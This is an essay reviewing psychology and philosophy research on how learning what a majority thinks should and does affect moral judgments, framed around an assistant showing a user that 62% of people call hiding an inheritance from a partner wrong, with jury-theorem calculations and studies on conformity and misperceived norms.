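People who treat a majority as evidence should care how it formed. In one experiment that Oktar and Lombrozo review, adults learned how a group's opinions were divided and how its majority had formed. They were more confident that the majority was right if the group had discussed the question than if an angry member had forced the others to agree. Someone who only wanted to fit in would have no reason to make this distinction, and might even find the angry group harder to defy. On trivia questions, people's estimates also come close to those of a Bayesian model that treats the division of opinion as evidence about the truth.

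Majorities can also change how people interpret other evidence. Garcia and colleagues (2021) had 241 students vote on a verdict, deliberate as a jury and vote again. Capuano and Chekroun report that changes in how the students evaluated the evidence partly explained the changes in their votes. Similarly, a user who sees the 62% might give more weight to the partner's reliance on the shared budget. This is less worrying than if the user simply followed the figure, because they are still weighing reasons. But it is hard for an observer to tell whether the user has corrected an oversight or found a justification for agreeing with the majority.

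### From what is common to what is permitted

A descriptive norm is what people in a group do, and an injunctive norm is what they approve of. The two usually go together. For example, most people talk quietly in libraries, and most think people should. In *People Update Their Injunctive Norm and Moral Beliefs*, Deutchman, Kraft-Todd and colleagues ran six studies with 2,671 participants to test whether people infer how much others approve of a behavior from how common it is. Participants judged a behavior, read that either 20% or 80% of people did it, and judged it again.

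Participants rated common behaviors as more moral than before and uncommon ones as less moral, with a larger change for the common ones. Their beliefs about what other people consider moral changed more than their own moral judgments did. Ratings also changed more for fairness and social conventions than for harm or personal preferences.

That last difference makes sense if people are inferring rules. Deutchman and colleagues draw on the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, who distinguishes social norms, which people follow because others do and expect it, from moral norms, which they follow regardless. Majority opinion can determine whether arriving early for dinner is rude, but not whether cruelty is harmful. Lisciandra and colleagues also found more conformity on social norms and decency than on moral norms, and Kim and colleagues (2016) found that four-year-olds gave in to a group more readily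 on social conventions than on moral questions. Chen and colleagues' results fit this explanation less well, since the severity of a Reddit dilemma did not consistently affect how often people moved.

Whether to disclose the inheritance is partly a matter of convention, because couples differ in what they expect to share. If 62% of people in the user's community think partners should disclose an inheritance, the user's partner probably expected to be told, and the user may have broken an expectation they didn't know existed. The figure would then be relevant even if those people had no special moral insight. A figure from a country with other customs would be much weaker evidence of what the partner expected.

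However, Deutchman and colleagues told people what others *do*, while most opinion figures, including the 62%, describe what others *judge*. The two can conflict. If an assistant told a user that a third of people hide money from their partners, the user might feel excused, even if most people (including some who hide money) think it is wrong. The researchers also cite studies in which, where littering was common, people littered more when a message opposed it than when there was no message. An assistant that reports both that a behavior is common and that most people condemn it can't assume that the condemnation will have the stronger effect.

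### Four reasons to stay put

Learning that others disagree leaves many people unmoved, and Oktar and Lombrozo explain this with what they call the paths to persistence model. It has four paths, any of which can be enough to keep a belief in place:

- *Informational:* the person thinks those who disagree are ignorant, biased or copying one another. The user decides that strangers who never met the grandmother can't judge what she wanted.
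- *Functional:* changing the belief would cost something, such as a friendship or self-respect. Admitting that the secret was wrong would mean seeing years of the relationship differently.
- *Ontological:* the person thinks there is no fact to be right about, or that nobody could know it. The user decides that how couples handle money is a matter of taste.
- *Computational:* the person lacks the time, attention or background knowledge to think the disagreement through. The user skims past the percentage because the bank's letter arrives tomorrow.

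Each path can also lead people to change their views. A person who has just moved to a new town may gain friends by adopting local views, and someone who thinks a question has an objective answer has more reason to care what informed people think about it.

The paths also affect one another. A recommendation from 85% of experts is a good reason to buy a Wi-Fi router, but a weaker reason to buy a painting for one's own bedroom. Oktar and Lombrozo's review also reports that seeing an issue as subjective makes people more responsive to the opinions of people they know and less responsive to those of anonymous strangers online. This makes sense because agreeing with friends brings social benefits even when there is no correct answer. Most agreement figures an assistant shows describe strangers, so a user who thinks morality is subjective will probably disregard them.

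The functional path may depend partly on people overestimating how much they would be punished for changing their minds. PsyPost's *People consistently overestimate the social backlash of changing their political beliefs* describes research by Trevor Spelman, a doctoral student at Northwestern University, and colleagues. If people generally make this mistake, some of them are holding on to beliefs to avoid a backlash that would be milder than they expect.

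### Learning that most people disagree

Oktar and Lombrozo (2025), in *How Beliefs Persist Amid Controversy*, tested the model on 1,250 Americans matched to the census by race and sex. The study covered 96 issues from science, politics, religion and morality. Participants gave their own view, estimated how many Americans disagreed with it, and then saw the actual figure from an opinion poll. The analysis covers people who held a minority view.

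Many participants did not know how unusual their view was. The 29 people who thought that killing a person can never be justified guessed, on average, that 30% of Americans disagreed, when 86% did. The 45 people who thought it always acceptable to steal food if one can't afford it guessed 53%, when the actual figure was 90%. Across all the issues, disagreement was about 25 percentage points higher than participants assumed.

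Even so, most of them held on to their views. In their review, the researchers say that about 85% did not question their view and about 75% did not change it. The detailed results support these rounded figures. Participants judged up to three issues each, and on the first, second and third, 87% to 89% of responses showed no questioning and 74% to 77% showed no change of belief.

About twice as many responses showed a changed belief as showed any questioning, so some people apparently changed their belief without feeling that they had questioned it. People may also be reluctant to admit being influenced. In studies from 2007, Pronin and colleagues found that students saw themselves as less susceptible to influence than their peers. The 85% is therefore the share who *say* the disagreement didn't make them question their view.

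Distrust of the polls explains little, since 14% of participants who trusted the polls questioned their own views, compared with 11% of those who didn't. Participants' opinions of the people who disagreed with them mattered more. Those who thought these people were poorly informed or biased were less likely to question their own view, particularly on issues they considered objective. Larger majorities led to more questioning. Oktar and Lombrozo did not test the computational path in this study because, in earlier work, questions about it had explained almost none of the differences between people.

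For *Mechanisms of Belief Persistence in the Face of Societal Disagreement*, Oktar and Lombrozo had also asked 356 Americans to consider their own estimate of how many people disagreed with them on issues such as eating meat or gun laws, and to explain their response. Overall, 86% did not question their view, rising to 89% on moral issues. In 57% of the explanations that could be classified, people said they had better evidence or judgment. One participant wrote, "I honestly think that people believing this are unintelligent." In another 13%, people said that the issue was subjective, unknowable or difficult, and in only 6% did they mention personal or social drawbacks. The 6% is probably too low, since few people would notice or admit that they hold a belief because their friends do.

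In a second experiment, which gave 354 people a fixed list of reasons, participants relied less on the ignorance of others for moral issues than for scientific ones, and more on the idea that there is no knowable answer. *Ideological Differences in Paths to Persistence* found that liberals and conservatives in a sample of 2,000 Americans persisted at similar rates but gave different reasons.

In the first experiment, 62 of the 356 participants had not made up their minds about the issue. The published counts imply that about half of them said the disagreement made them question their view, compared with 6% of those who had an opinion. The undecided group is small, and it is odd to ask people without a view whether they question it, but the difference suggests that users without a settled view are easier to sway.

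### How most people can stay put while the average moves

High rates of persistence are consistent with the experiments in which opinion figures changed moral judgments, because the average judgment can move when only a minority of people change theirs.

In a further study, Oktar and Lombrozo gave 813 people four ways to describe their reaction to the actual level of disagreement. People reported no change in 74% of responses, a move to neutral in 13%, a move closer to the people who disagreed in 7%, and a move further away from them in 5%. If a move to neutral counts as a move towards the other side, people moved that way in about 21% of responses. In the Reddit experiment, 27% of judgments weakened among people who learned that they were in the minority. These results are close, given how different the issues and measures were.

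When a study reports only an average, a small shift could also come from large changes in a minority of people. Telling people about a scientific consensus typically shifts their beliefs by 0.1 to 0.3 standard deviations, according to Oktar and Lombrozo's review. That is 2 to 6 points on a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 20. If only a quarter of people moved, they would have shifted by an average of 8 to 24 points. In the first Duke experiment, bare counts moved moral ratings by about 0.6 points on a scale from 0 to 10, which would be an average of about 2.4 points for a quarter of the participants. The quarter is only an illustration, because we can't tell from these averages how many people moved.

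Showing an assistant's users how many others agree could therefore move a few of them much too far while others ignore useful evidence. A person who guesses that 30% disagree, learns that 86% do, and feels no need to think again may also be making a mistake. The average change in judgment could look about right even if both errors were common.

### Moral conviction

One source of resistance is moral conviction, the sense that one's position is a matter of right and wrong rather than preference. In the torture experiment, students with stronger moral conviction resisted the majority more, both in public and in private, so conviction seems to do more than give people the courage to disagree aloud. But the students already held their convictions before the experiment, and those with strong convictions may also have thought more about torture or been surer of their facts, either of which could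 have made them harder to sway.

Other results also suggest that moral views are hard to change. When Oktar and Lombrozo showed 399 people real polls on which Americans were almost evenly split, nearly 99% of those with a view on a moral issue said the disagreement didn't make them question it, compared with 93% on scientific issues. The moral issues were familiar public controversies, such as doctor-assisted suicide and medical testing on animals. Few people have a settled conviction about whether a stranger should have told their partner about an inheritance, which may be one reason figures showing how many others agree have a visible effect on everyday dilemmas.

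People with firm moral views may keep them when the majority disagrees, but become less willing to act on them. Bolderdijk and Cornelissen (2022) studied 93 vegetarians and vegans in the Netherlands, who presumably had firm views about eating animals. Capuano and Chekroun report that these participants avoided signing a petition for vegan options when the majority around them refused to sign it. The user with the inheritance might remain sure that keeping the secret was fine, but still tell their partner after learning that 62% of people would call it wrong.

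## When a majority is evidence about right and wrong

Someone who confesses a secret because 62% of people would call it wrong may be giving in to the crowd or responding sensibly to evidence. To tell which, we need to know how much evidence a majority provides. For factual questions, we can calculate this with probability theory if we make some assumptions about the people asked. Philosophers disagree about whether the same calculation applies to moral questions and, if it does, what a person should do with the evidence.

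### Counting verdicts

Suppose for now that hiding the inheritance either was wrong or wasn't, and that each person asked has the same chance, p, of judging it correctly whichever is the case. Suppose also that people judge independently, so that anyone who knew the correct answer could not use one person's verdict to predict another's. If a people call the hiding wrong and b people don't, Bayes' theorem (the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence) gives:

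log-odds after = log-odds before + (a − b) × ln(p / (1 − p))

The odds are the probability that the hiding was wrong divided by the probability that it wasn't, and the log-odds are their natural logarithm. Each verdict of "wrong" multiplies the odds by p/(1 − p), and each verdict of "not wrong" divides them by the same amount. Opposite verdicts therefore cancel, and only the surplus on the larger side affects the odds.

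If the 62% comes from 100 people, the surplus is 62 − 38 = 24. Suppose p is 0.55, so that people do only slightly better than a coin toss, and the user starts at even odds. Each surplus verdict multiplies the odds that the hiding was wrong by 0.55/0.45, or about 1.22, so 24 of them bring the odds to about 123 to 1, a probability above 99%.

List (2004), in *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin*, derived this rule from Condorcet's 1785 model of juries. List compares a jury of 12 that votes unanimously to convict with a jury of 1,000 that votes to convict by 507 to 493. The second vote is stronger evidence of guilt, even though the majority is only 50.7%, because its surplus is 14 votes rather than 12. Similarly, 62% of 50 people would give the user odds of about 11 to 1, while 62% of 1,000 people would leave practically no doubt. So in this model a percentage means little without the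 number of people behind it, which the assistant didn't give.

Condorcet's jury theorem, the best-known result from the model, describes how reliable majorities are in general. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), if p is above one half and people judge independently, the majority's chance of being right rises toward certainty as the group grows. With p at 0.55, the majority is right about 84% of the time in a group of 101 people and about 99.9% of the time in a group of 1,001. If p is below one half, the majority in a large group is almost always wrong.

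### How much depends on the assumptions

If p is exactly 0.5, the logarithm in the rule is zero and the figure carries no information, however lopsided the split. The same is true if the user thinks people are equally likely to be better or worse than chance at judging such cases, because the two possibilities cancel out. Romeijn and Atkinson, in *A Condorcet Jury Theorem for Unknown Juror Competence*, treat p as unknown and find that the total number of people then matters as well as the surplus. If we assume only that people do at least as well as a coin toss, a split of 62 to 38 still makes it about 99% likely that the majority is right. The strength of the evidence therefore depends greatly on whether people are better than chance at judging other couples' finances, but very little on how much better they are.

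The rule also assumes that people are equally good at recognizing wrong acts and innocent ones. List shows that without this assumption, the surplus is no longer enough. Suppose people readily condemn secrets about money: 80% would call keeping one wrong if it was wrong, and 45% would do so even if it wasn't. If 62 people called it wrong and 38 didn't, the result would favor the view that it *wasn't* wrong, by about 16 to 1. Only 20% of people would excuse a wrong act, while 55% would excuse an innocent one, so each verdict of "not wrong" is stronger evidence than each verdict of "wrong", and the 38 together outweigh the 62. To use the figure properly, a user would have to know how often people condemn this sort of thing even when it isn't wrong.

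Independence is the least realistic assumption. People who never speak to each other can still make the same mistakes for the same reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists shared evidence, shared concepts and a shared language among the causes, and secret voting removes none of these. On a forum like r/AmItheAsshole, everyone reads the same account, written by one party to the conflict. If the user's account left out that the partner had taken a second job to cover the rent, a million readers would all judge without knowing it.

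A formula from survey statistics gives a rough estimate of how much correlated errors weaken the evidence. If the correlation between any two people's errors is r, then the judgments of n people carry about as much information as those of n / (1 + (n − 1) × r) independent people. With r at 0.1, 100 people count as 100/10.9, or about nine. If those nine divide in the same proportions, the surplus falls from 24 to about 2.2, and the odds fall from 123:1 to roughly 1.6:1.

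| Chance that each person is right | Odds that the hiding was wrong, independent judgments | Odds with a correlation of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 1 to 123 | 1 to 1.6 |
| 0.50 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| 0.51 | 2.6 to 1 | 1.1 to 1 |
| 0.55 | 123 to 1 | 1.6 to 1 |
| 0.60 | 17,000 to 1 | 2.4 to 1 |

Treating 100 correlated verdicts as nine independent ones is an approximation, because real opinions can depend on one another in many ways, such as when everyone copies a few leaders. A fuller model, in which the whole crowd is more accurate on some questions than on others, gives about 1.5 to 1 for the same average accuracy and correlation, so the approximation is close here. The correlation of 0.1 is only an illustration, and the true value for a moral question could easily be higher.

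Asking more people hardly helps when their judgments are correlated. At a correlation of 0.1, a crowd of any size counts as no more than ten independent people. The encyclopedia describes a more recent jury theorem with a similar conclusion, that very large majorities are right only about as often as their shared circumstances point towards the truth. If everyone's common evidence is misleading one time in five, even an infinitely large crowd will be wrong one time in five.

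### What people infer from vote splits

People's inferences from a percentage can be more or less reasonable, even though they don't calculate logarithms. In 2024, Oktar and Lombrozo, working with the psychologist Thomas Griffiths, tested how reasonable these inferences are in three experiments with 886 Americans. Participants imagined a game show in which a jury from the audience votes on whether a statement is true. In the first two experiments, they saw only the vote split, such as 12 for "true" and 17 for "false", and rated how likely the unseen statement was to be true.

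Of the three formulas the researchers compared with these ratings, the best match was a Bayesian model that divides the number of "true" votes plus one by the total number of votes plus two. For 62 votes out of 100, that gives 63/102, or about 62%. On splits that the researchers chose because the formulas gave different predictions, average ratings followed this model closely (a correlation of 0.92) and showed no clear relation to a formula based on the surplus. In the third experiment, participants gave their own estimates for real trivia statements before seeing the split. A version of the model that combined those estimates with the split again fit best overall, although it was the best fit for fewer than half of the participants.

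This is Bayesian reasoning, but it starts from a different assumption than Condorcet's. Condorcet's model treats 100 verdicts as 100 weak clues that add up, which is how 62% becomes near certainty. The model that matched participants' ratings treats the share of people who believe a statement as a guide to the probability that it is true, so 62% stays close to 62%. If the jurors really are independent and better than chance, that is much too cautious. If their errors are correlated at 0.1, it is almost exactly right, since odds of 1.6 to 1 are a probability of about 61%. (The match depends on the numbers chosen for the example, so it isn't a general vindication of the strategy.)

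In *Social Prevalence Is Rationally Integrated in Belief Updating*, Orticio, Martí and Kidd found a similar sensitivity with real beliefs. They asked 608 American adults how likely it was that conspiracy theories and pseudoscientific claims, such as that the Earth is flat, were true, and how many people out of 100 believed each one. Participants then saw how many of ten survey respondents supposedly believed each claim. When that share was well above their own estimate, their rating of the claim's likelihood rose by about five or six points on a 100-point scale, compared with about one point or less when the share matched their estimate. They changed their ratings more for claims they were unsure about, as a Bayesian would. This shows that people weigh such information sensibly against what they already think, but it doesn't show that a rise of five points was the right amount.

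People seem to do worse with copied opinions. According to Oktar and Lombrozo's review, people often discount repeated second-hand information less than they should, and in some studies they didn't distinguish it from independent information at all unless the researchers prompted them to. The jurors in the game show were supposed to have voted independently, so those experiments avoided the problem. But the problem does affect figures from a forum whose members read one another's replies, and figures that many users have already seen. Still, if a novice hears an expert's view before voting, both the novice's vote and the combined result may become more accurate.

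All these experiments were about factual claims. Oktar, Lombrozo and Griffiths leave open whether their results extend to controversies like abortion, where people disagree about who is reliable and whether the question has an objective answer.

### Whether there is anything to be right about

The calculation works only if the moral question has a correct answer before the poll. Some philosophers think moral questions have no correct answers, because calling an act wrong expresses an attitude towards it instead of describing a fact. On that view, a crowd has no wrongness to detect, so p has no meaning, and the 62% shows only how people feel about secrets and money.

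The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that jury theorems don't require a fully objective moral reality. If a society's own agreements or practices create its moral facts, a majority can still be right or wrong about them, as long as the society settled them before the poll. The more common difficulty, at least in politics, is an unclear question. "Was it wrong?" could mean that the user broke a promise, that the partner ended up worse off, or that the user should feel ashamed. People who answer different questions aren't agreeing or disagreeing with each other, and there is no single probability p that each of them is right.

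The figure matters most to a cultural relativist, who thinks that right and wrong depend on a culture's practices. In *How Rational Level-Splitting Beliefs Can Help You Respond to Moral Disagreement*, Turnbull and Sampson imagine two careful reasoners, Brenna and Peyton, who disagree about eating meat. Brenna is a relativist and counts their culture's acceptance of meat as part of the case for permitting it. Peyton thinks that moral truths don't depend on cultural practices and gives this acceptance no weight. If 62% of the user's own community condemn hiding an inheritance, Brenna would think that this bears directly on whether it was wrong, while Peyton would think that it could at most suggest a mistake in someone's reasoning.

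Even if there were no moral facts, other people's opinions could still be relevant. Allan Gibbard, a philosopher who thinks moral judgments express the acceptance of norms, holds that under the right conditions, someone else independently finding a norm credible counts in favor of accepting it oneself. A user who shared this view could still give the 62% some weight, but could no longer use the formula to work out how much.

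### Disagreement as a reason to reconsider

The strongest case for letting the figure change one's judgment at all treats it as higher-order evidence, which is evidence about how well one has judged. In *Moral Testimony as Higher-Order Evidence*, Lee, Robson and Sinclair give the example of a diner who quickly works out that their share of the bill is £17.88, then learns that the other nine diners all got £17.99. It would be strange for the diner not to become less confident, even though the others have offered no new arithmetic. Likewise, if the user with the inheritance had overlooked something, they would expect many others to disagree with them.

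The philosophers David Christensen and Adam Elga hold conciliatory views, on which people should adjust their beliefs when they learn that an epistemic peer disagrees. A peer is someone roughly as well informed and as good at judging the question as they are. Others, such as Thomas Kelly and Jennifer Lackey, think a person can sometimes keep a belief unchanged if they had good enough reasons for it. On their views, a user who has correctly weighed the grandmother's wishes against the partner's reliance on the shared budget needn't change their judgment just because others weighed them badly. But a user who has weighed them badly will feel just as entitled to keep their judgment.

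Even conciliatory views don't settle what to do with an anonymous majority, because the user doesn't know whether it consists of peers. Turnbull and Sampson point out that not even Brenna and Peyton would count as peers by Elga's strict test. People who disagree about one moral question usually disagree about many related ones, which gives each reason to doubt the other's judgment. The people behind the 62% also know less than the user about what the grandmother asked for and what the couple had promised each other.

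But those people have one clear advantage because none of them gets to keep the money. *In defense of moral testimony* (Sliwa, 2012) describes a couple who wonder whether it would be fair to ask the richer set of parents to pay more towards their wedding. The couple will have to cover any shortfall themselves, so they have a motive to conclude that it would be fair, and they do well to ask a friend who has no such motive. People find it hard to tell how much self-interest has biased their reasoning, let alone correct for it. The user with the inheritance is in much the same position, so strangers could be worth hearing on this question even if they are generally no wiser than the user.

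### The case against moral deference

Moral deference means adopting a moral view because someone else holds it, without grasping the reasons for it. Many philosophers find this troubling, unlike deference about geography. Alison Hills argued in 2009 that adults who can think about moral questions for themselves have strong reasons to do so. In her best-known example, Eleanor has always enjoyed eating meat but begins to see that it raises moral issues. Instead of thinking further, she asks a reliable friend, who tells her that eating meat is wrong, and she accepts the answer.

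On this view, Eleanor lacks moral understanding, which Hills describes as the ability to give and follow moral explanations and to draw moral conclusions for oneself. A user who accepts "it was wrong" because of the 62% may have a true belief, but they couldn't explain it to their partner or work out whether it would also be wrong to hide a small work bonus.

According to *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony*, Hills and Sarah McGrath also argue that deference conflicts with morally worthy action, which is doing the right thing for the reasons that make it right. Suppose the user tells their partner about the money because most people disapprove of hiding it. The partner learns the truth, but the user hasn't acted out of concern for the partner's interest in knowing it, and the partner could reasonably be hurt to find out that the user was persuaded by a percentage.

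McGrath also argues that if there were deep moral facts that some people were better placed to discover, deferring to those people should seem as ordinary as deferring to scientists. It doesn't, which may be a reason to doubt that such facts exist. If they don't exist, the majority can't know them, and this would undermine its authority more thoroughly than the point about understanding does.

Lee and colleagues explore a moderate position, on which other people's moral opinions are never a good basis for forming a judgment but can be a good reason to revise one. Someone who becomes less confident or suspends judgment doesn't adopt a new moral belief, so they aren't left with one they can't explain. Lee and colleagues cite James Fritz, who argued in 2018 that objections to moral deference allow people to lower their confidence when others disagree, but not to switch sides. They are unsure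 whether moral opinions can be a reason for revision in as wide a range of cases as other opinions can, because morality is closely connected to action.

Under the moderate position, it matters when users see the figure. Participants in the Reddit experiment could only revise a verdict they had already given. But if an assistant opens with "62% say yes" before the user has reached a verdict, the user may base their first judgment on that figure, which the moderate position rules out.

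### Replies in defense of deference

Sliwa denies that moral testimony is special. In one case, a man asks a friend whether to save a drowning child at the cost of an expensive suit. This disturbs us because he doesn't know the answer, but given that he doesn't, asking is the best thing he can do. Sliwa also argues that some people are better at particular moral distinctions because they have had more practice. Someone who grew up with many siblings may be quicker to notice unfairness, just as an experienced doctor reads X-rays better than a student. The student can learn from the doctor, and deferring on a moral question now may likewise help someone judge for themselves later.

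Hills would let the user take the 62% as advice to guide their own reflection. Sliwa replies that further reflection can make things worse. A person who distrusts their own judgment because they have something to gain may use the extra time to explain away an unwelcome answer. This is a problem for any standard that treats thinking for yourself as the safe option. An hour spent working out why 62% of people are mistaken about the inheritance could be independent thought or rationalization, and the two would look much the same from outside.

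David Enoch's *A Defense of Moral Deference* (2014) bases its case for deference on the risk to other people. If someone else is more likely to be right, and acting on one's own judgment is more likely to wrong a third party, then insisting on it puts one's moral independence ahead of the third party's interests. Here the third party is the partner. The argument is persuasive when the user knows of a better judge, but a percentage alone doesn't give the user that knowledge.

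The blog post *testimony and moral understanding* (2013) gives a shorter reply. It grants Hills's point that understanding is better than mere knowledge and that testimony yields only knowledge, but argues that it doesn't follow that people should disregard reliable testimony. Someone who ignores it gains no understanding and may lose the knowledge as well. In a later paper, *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, Sliwa goes further, arguing that moral understanding just is the ability to know right from wrong, and that Hills's emphasis on explanations neglects what people learn from first-hand experience.

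These replies give only limited support to showing opinion figures. Sliwa agrees that Eleanor does something wrong, on the grounds that eating meat is controversial. Thoughtful, well-informed people disagree about it, so Eleanor would have reached the opposite conclusion if she had happened to ask a different friend. Sliwa compares her to the owner of a supposed Monet, who can't simply side with one expert when the experts disagree about whether it is authentic. A survey solves part of this problem because its result doesn't depend on which friend Eleanor asks. But a result of 62 to 38 is a sign that the question is controversial. Sliwa's argument most clearly supports showing lopsided figures, but few users need these, since they already know, for example, that most people would save the child.

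### Conformity and reliability

In *Moral conformity and its philosophical lessons* (2020), the psychologist Vladimir Chituc and the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong consider what the experiments on conformity imply for this debate. They accept that people often conform because they treat others as informed, and not merely to fit in. But they argue that conformity still leads to unreliable moral judgments, which is a problem for the idea that humility is a moral virtue. A humble person takes other people's disagreement seriously, and humility is of little benefit if this makes their judgments less reliable.

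In the Duke University experiments, opposite counts led people to judge the same act differently, so the difference between the groups can't reflect anything about the act. If there is a truth, one group must have ended up further from it than the other.

However, those participants saw a count for only one side, and that may have caused the problem rather than listening to others. Showing the full split from a known population gives everyone the same information and would not push two users in opposite directions. Whether it makes their judgments more accurate again depends on whether the crowd does better than chance, and everyday moral questions have no answer key to check against. Confidence that conformity worsens moral judgment seems to me no easier to justify than confidence that it improves it.

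### What would count as distortion

Suppose the user starts out 75% confident that hiding the money was fine, because the grandmother asked for it, and so gives a 25% probability to its being wrong. The user then learns that 62 out of 100 people call it wrong. If each person has a 55% chance of being right and the judgments are independent, the probability that it was wrong should rise to about 98%. If the judgments have a correlation of 0.1, it should rise to only about 34%, and if people do no better than chance, it should stay at 25%. Whether the same change of mind is required, excessive or baseless therefore depends on how accurate and independent one assumes the crowd's judgments are.

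| Position | What the figure warrants | What would be distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence from independent, competent judges | Near certainty that it was wrong | Almost no move towards "wrong" is too large |
| Evidence from judges with correlated errors | A little more doubt | Becoming convinced that it was wrong |
| Steadfastness in disagreement | Possibly nothing, if the user's reasons were good | Dropping a well-founded view because many reject it |
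| Lowering confidence only, as Fritz allows | Less confidence or suspended judgment | Switching from "fine" to "wrong" on the figure alone |
| Hills's view of moral deference | At most a prompt to think again | Accepting "wrong" without seeing why |
| No moral truth to track | Information about people's attitudes | Treating the majority as having discovered something |
| Cultural relativism | Direct evidence, if it describes the user's own culture | Following a figure from a different culture |

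Users can also make a mistake by keeping their original judgment, for example if the judges are independent and competent, but this isn't distortion, because their judgment hasn't changed.

The second row is the most plausible of those that treat the figure as evidence, because people who judge the same one-sided story from within the same culture are bound to share errors. With odds of 1.6 to 1, the figure justifies a switch to "wrong" only for users who already thought that verdict at least 39% likely. A user who started at 45% should end up at about 56%, so switching isn't a distortion by this standard, but it would be for a user who started at 25%. We therefore can't tell how many switches are distortions without knowing how confident users were beforehand.

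This test covers only the size of the change. Hills's objection would remain even if the size were right, because the figure could still have replaced the user's own reasoning. A change of the wrong size can also be justified. The figure might lead a user to ask what the majority had noticed, remember that the partner turned down a job abroad because they thought the couple couldn't afford to move, and become convinced that the secret was wrong. That change is far larger than 62% warrants, but the job the partner gave up justifies it. Another test could compare the user's verdict with the one they reach after discussing the reasons on both sides, which wouldn't require a value for p.

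## Correcting mistaken beliefs about what others think

The user probably already has a guess about what others think, based on what friends have said about money and what nobody in the family mentions, so leaving out the 62% doesn't shield the user from other people's opinions. If that guess is badly wrong, the user may be giving in to a majority that doesn't exist. The strongest case for reporting opinion figures is that an accurate one could undo a distortion instead of causing one. This case needs evidence that such errors are common and that correcting them does people good, but evidence of the benefit is much harder to find.

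### How a group misjudges itself

Pluralistic ignorance occurs when members of a group misjudge what most of the group privately thinks, often because people hide their views. The standard example is drinking at American universities, which the psychologists Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller studied at Princeton in 1993. The error builds up in steps:

1. Many students have private doubts about how much people drink.
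2. They drink anyway and keep quiet about the doubts, because they think everyone expects it.
3. Each student sees the others drinking and concludes that they are comfortable with it. The student knows that their own behavior hides doubts, but doesn't suppose that other people's does too.
4. Each student feels alone in having doubts, which is one more reason to hide them.

Schroeder and Prentice (1998) summarize the evidence for this account in *Exposing Pluralistic Ignorance to Reduce Alcohol Use Among College Students*. In Prentice and Miller's research, students rated themselves as less comfortable with campus drinking than the average student and than their own friends. They also overestimated how much other students agreed with one another. In an earlier survey by Perkins and Berkowitz, almost two-thirds of students said that getting drunk occasionally was fine if it didn't interfere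 with grades or responsibilities. Fewer than 20% chose one of two more permissive statements, but over 60% thought one of those two described the general attitude on campus.

Prentice and Miller also found that male students' private attitudes moved over time towards the position they wrongly attributed to the average student, even though nobody had shown them what percentage of students held it.

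Schroeder and Prentice tried to break the cycle with 452 new students at Princeton. Some residential groups spent 20 minutes discussing the misperception and its possible causes, while others discussed how to make responsible decisions about alcohol. Four to six months later, 143 of the students answered a questionnaire. Those who had discussed the misperception reported an average of 3.10 drinks a week, compared with 5.05 for the others.

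That is a big difference, but the evidence for it is fairly thin. The result only just reached statistical significance, and the analysis treated students as independent even though they attended with people they lived among and probably drank with. More accurate beliefs about the average student don't seem to explain the difference, because the gap between students' own comfort and the comfort they attributed to others shrank about equally after both kinds of discussion. Schroeder and Prentice think that students felt less pressure to drink once they knew that support for drinking wasn't unanimous. Learning this together may also have helped, because each student knew that the others had heard it too, whereas a user who reads a percentage in a private chat doesn't know whether anyone else has seen it.

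### Saudi men and their neighbors

The best evidence that a number alone can free people to act on their own views comes from Saudi Arabia, where husbands commonly have the final say on whether their wives work. In *Misperceived Social Norms*, Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) recruited 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh for sessions of 30 men from the same area. On average, a man knew half of the others in his session. In an anonymous survey, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. The researchers then offered rewards for guessing how many in the session had agreed, and about three-quarters of the men guessed too low.

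A random half of the men learned the true number. Every man then chose between a gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching app. Among men who hadn't learned the number, 23% chose the app, and learning it raised that share by 9 percentage points. The increase came from the men who had guessed too low, whose sign-up rate rose from 21% to about 33%, while learning the number made no difference to the rest.

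Three to five months later, about 16% of the informed men reported that their wives had since applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6% of the other men. About 6% of the informed men said their wives had been to an interview, compared with 1% of the others. The sample was too small to show whether more of the informed men's wives had found work.

Bursztyn and colleagues checked whether the men had just told researchers what they thought they should say, in which case their low guesses about one another could have been right. In a national survey of about 1,500 married men, half answered the question directly, and 82% agreed. The other half said only how many statements on a list they agreed with, which hid their answer to any one statement. The estimated share who agreed was still 80%. In another survey, men who rarely discussed the subject with friends and relatives had much larger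 misperceptions than men who often did, as one would expect if the misperceptions persist because people don't talk about the subject.

The team also worked with a survey company that offered about 300 women a choice between interviewing people by phone from home and interviewing them in malls for higher pay. Some of the women first read that 82% of about 1,500 married Saudi men aged 18 to 35 had agreed with the statement. This raised the share choosing the malls by 15 percentage points, from 18%. Of these experiments, this one is most like an assistant's answer, except that the women learned who the respondents were, how many there were and what they had agreed to.

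The misperception seems fairly robust. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers* describes a survey at King Saud University in Riyadh that found largely the same misperception among male and female students. The pattern differed markedly for questions about how women's work affects the family, so correcting a belief about one question may not help with a closely related one.

### How common the errors are

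Bursztyn and Yang (2022), in *Misperceptions About Others*, reviewed 81 papers on what people believe about other people's views, behavior and characteristics. They found that most respondents came within half a standard deviation of the truth on only a fifth of the beliefs that could be checked. In almost half of the cases, at least two and a half times as many people erred in one direction as in the other, which random guessing wouldn't produce.

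These errors may look worse than they are, for two reasons. Researchers may be more likely to publish a study if it finds a misperception. Studies also usually measure people's opinions by asking them, and on a sensitive subject people's guesses about others could be more accurate than their answers about themselves. In that case, an assistant that corrects a user's guess with a survey figure might replace a good estimate with one that makes people look better than they are.

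Accurate information generally improved people's beliefs. Beliefs moved in the intended direction in all but one of the studies that tried to change them, and at least halfway to the truth in about 40% of those where the truth was known. Stories and training tended to correct beliefs more than statistics did, which is evidence against showing only a percentage. Researchers found large changes in behavior mostly when they measured it immediately afterwards.

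### Beliefs about political opponents

People are wrong about other groups' views more often than about their own group's. Bursztyn and Yang found that people tend to assume that members of their own group share their views and that outsiders hold the opposite ones. Most of the evidence for this comparison comes from American Democrats and Republicans.

Mernyk and colleagues (2022) found that Democrats and Republicans greatly overestimated how many of their opponents would support political violence. Learning the true level reduced their own support for it, and the reduction was still detectable about a month later. Voelkel and colleagues (2024) tested 25 short treatments on more than 30,000 Americans and found that correcting misperceptions of opponents' views was among the most effective ways to reduce support for undemocratic practices.

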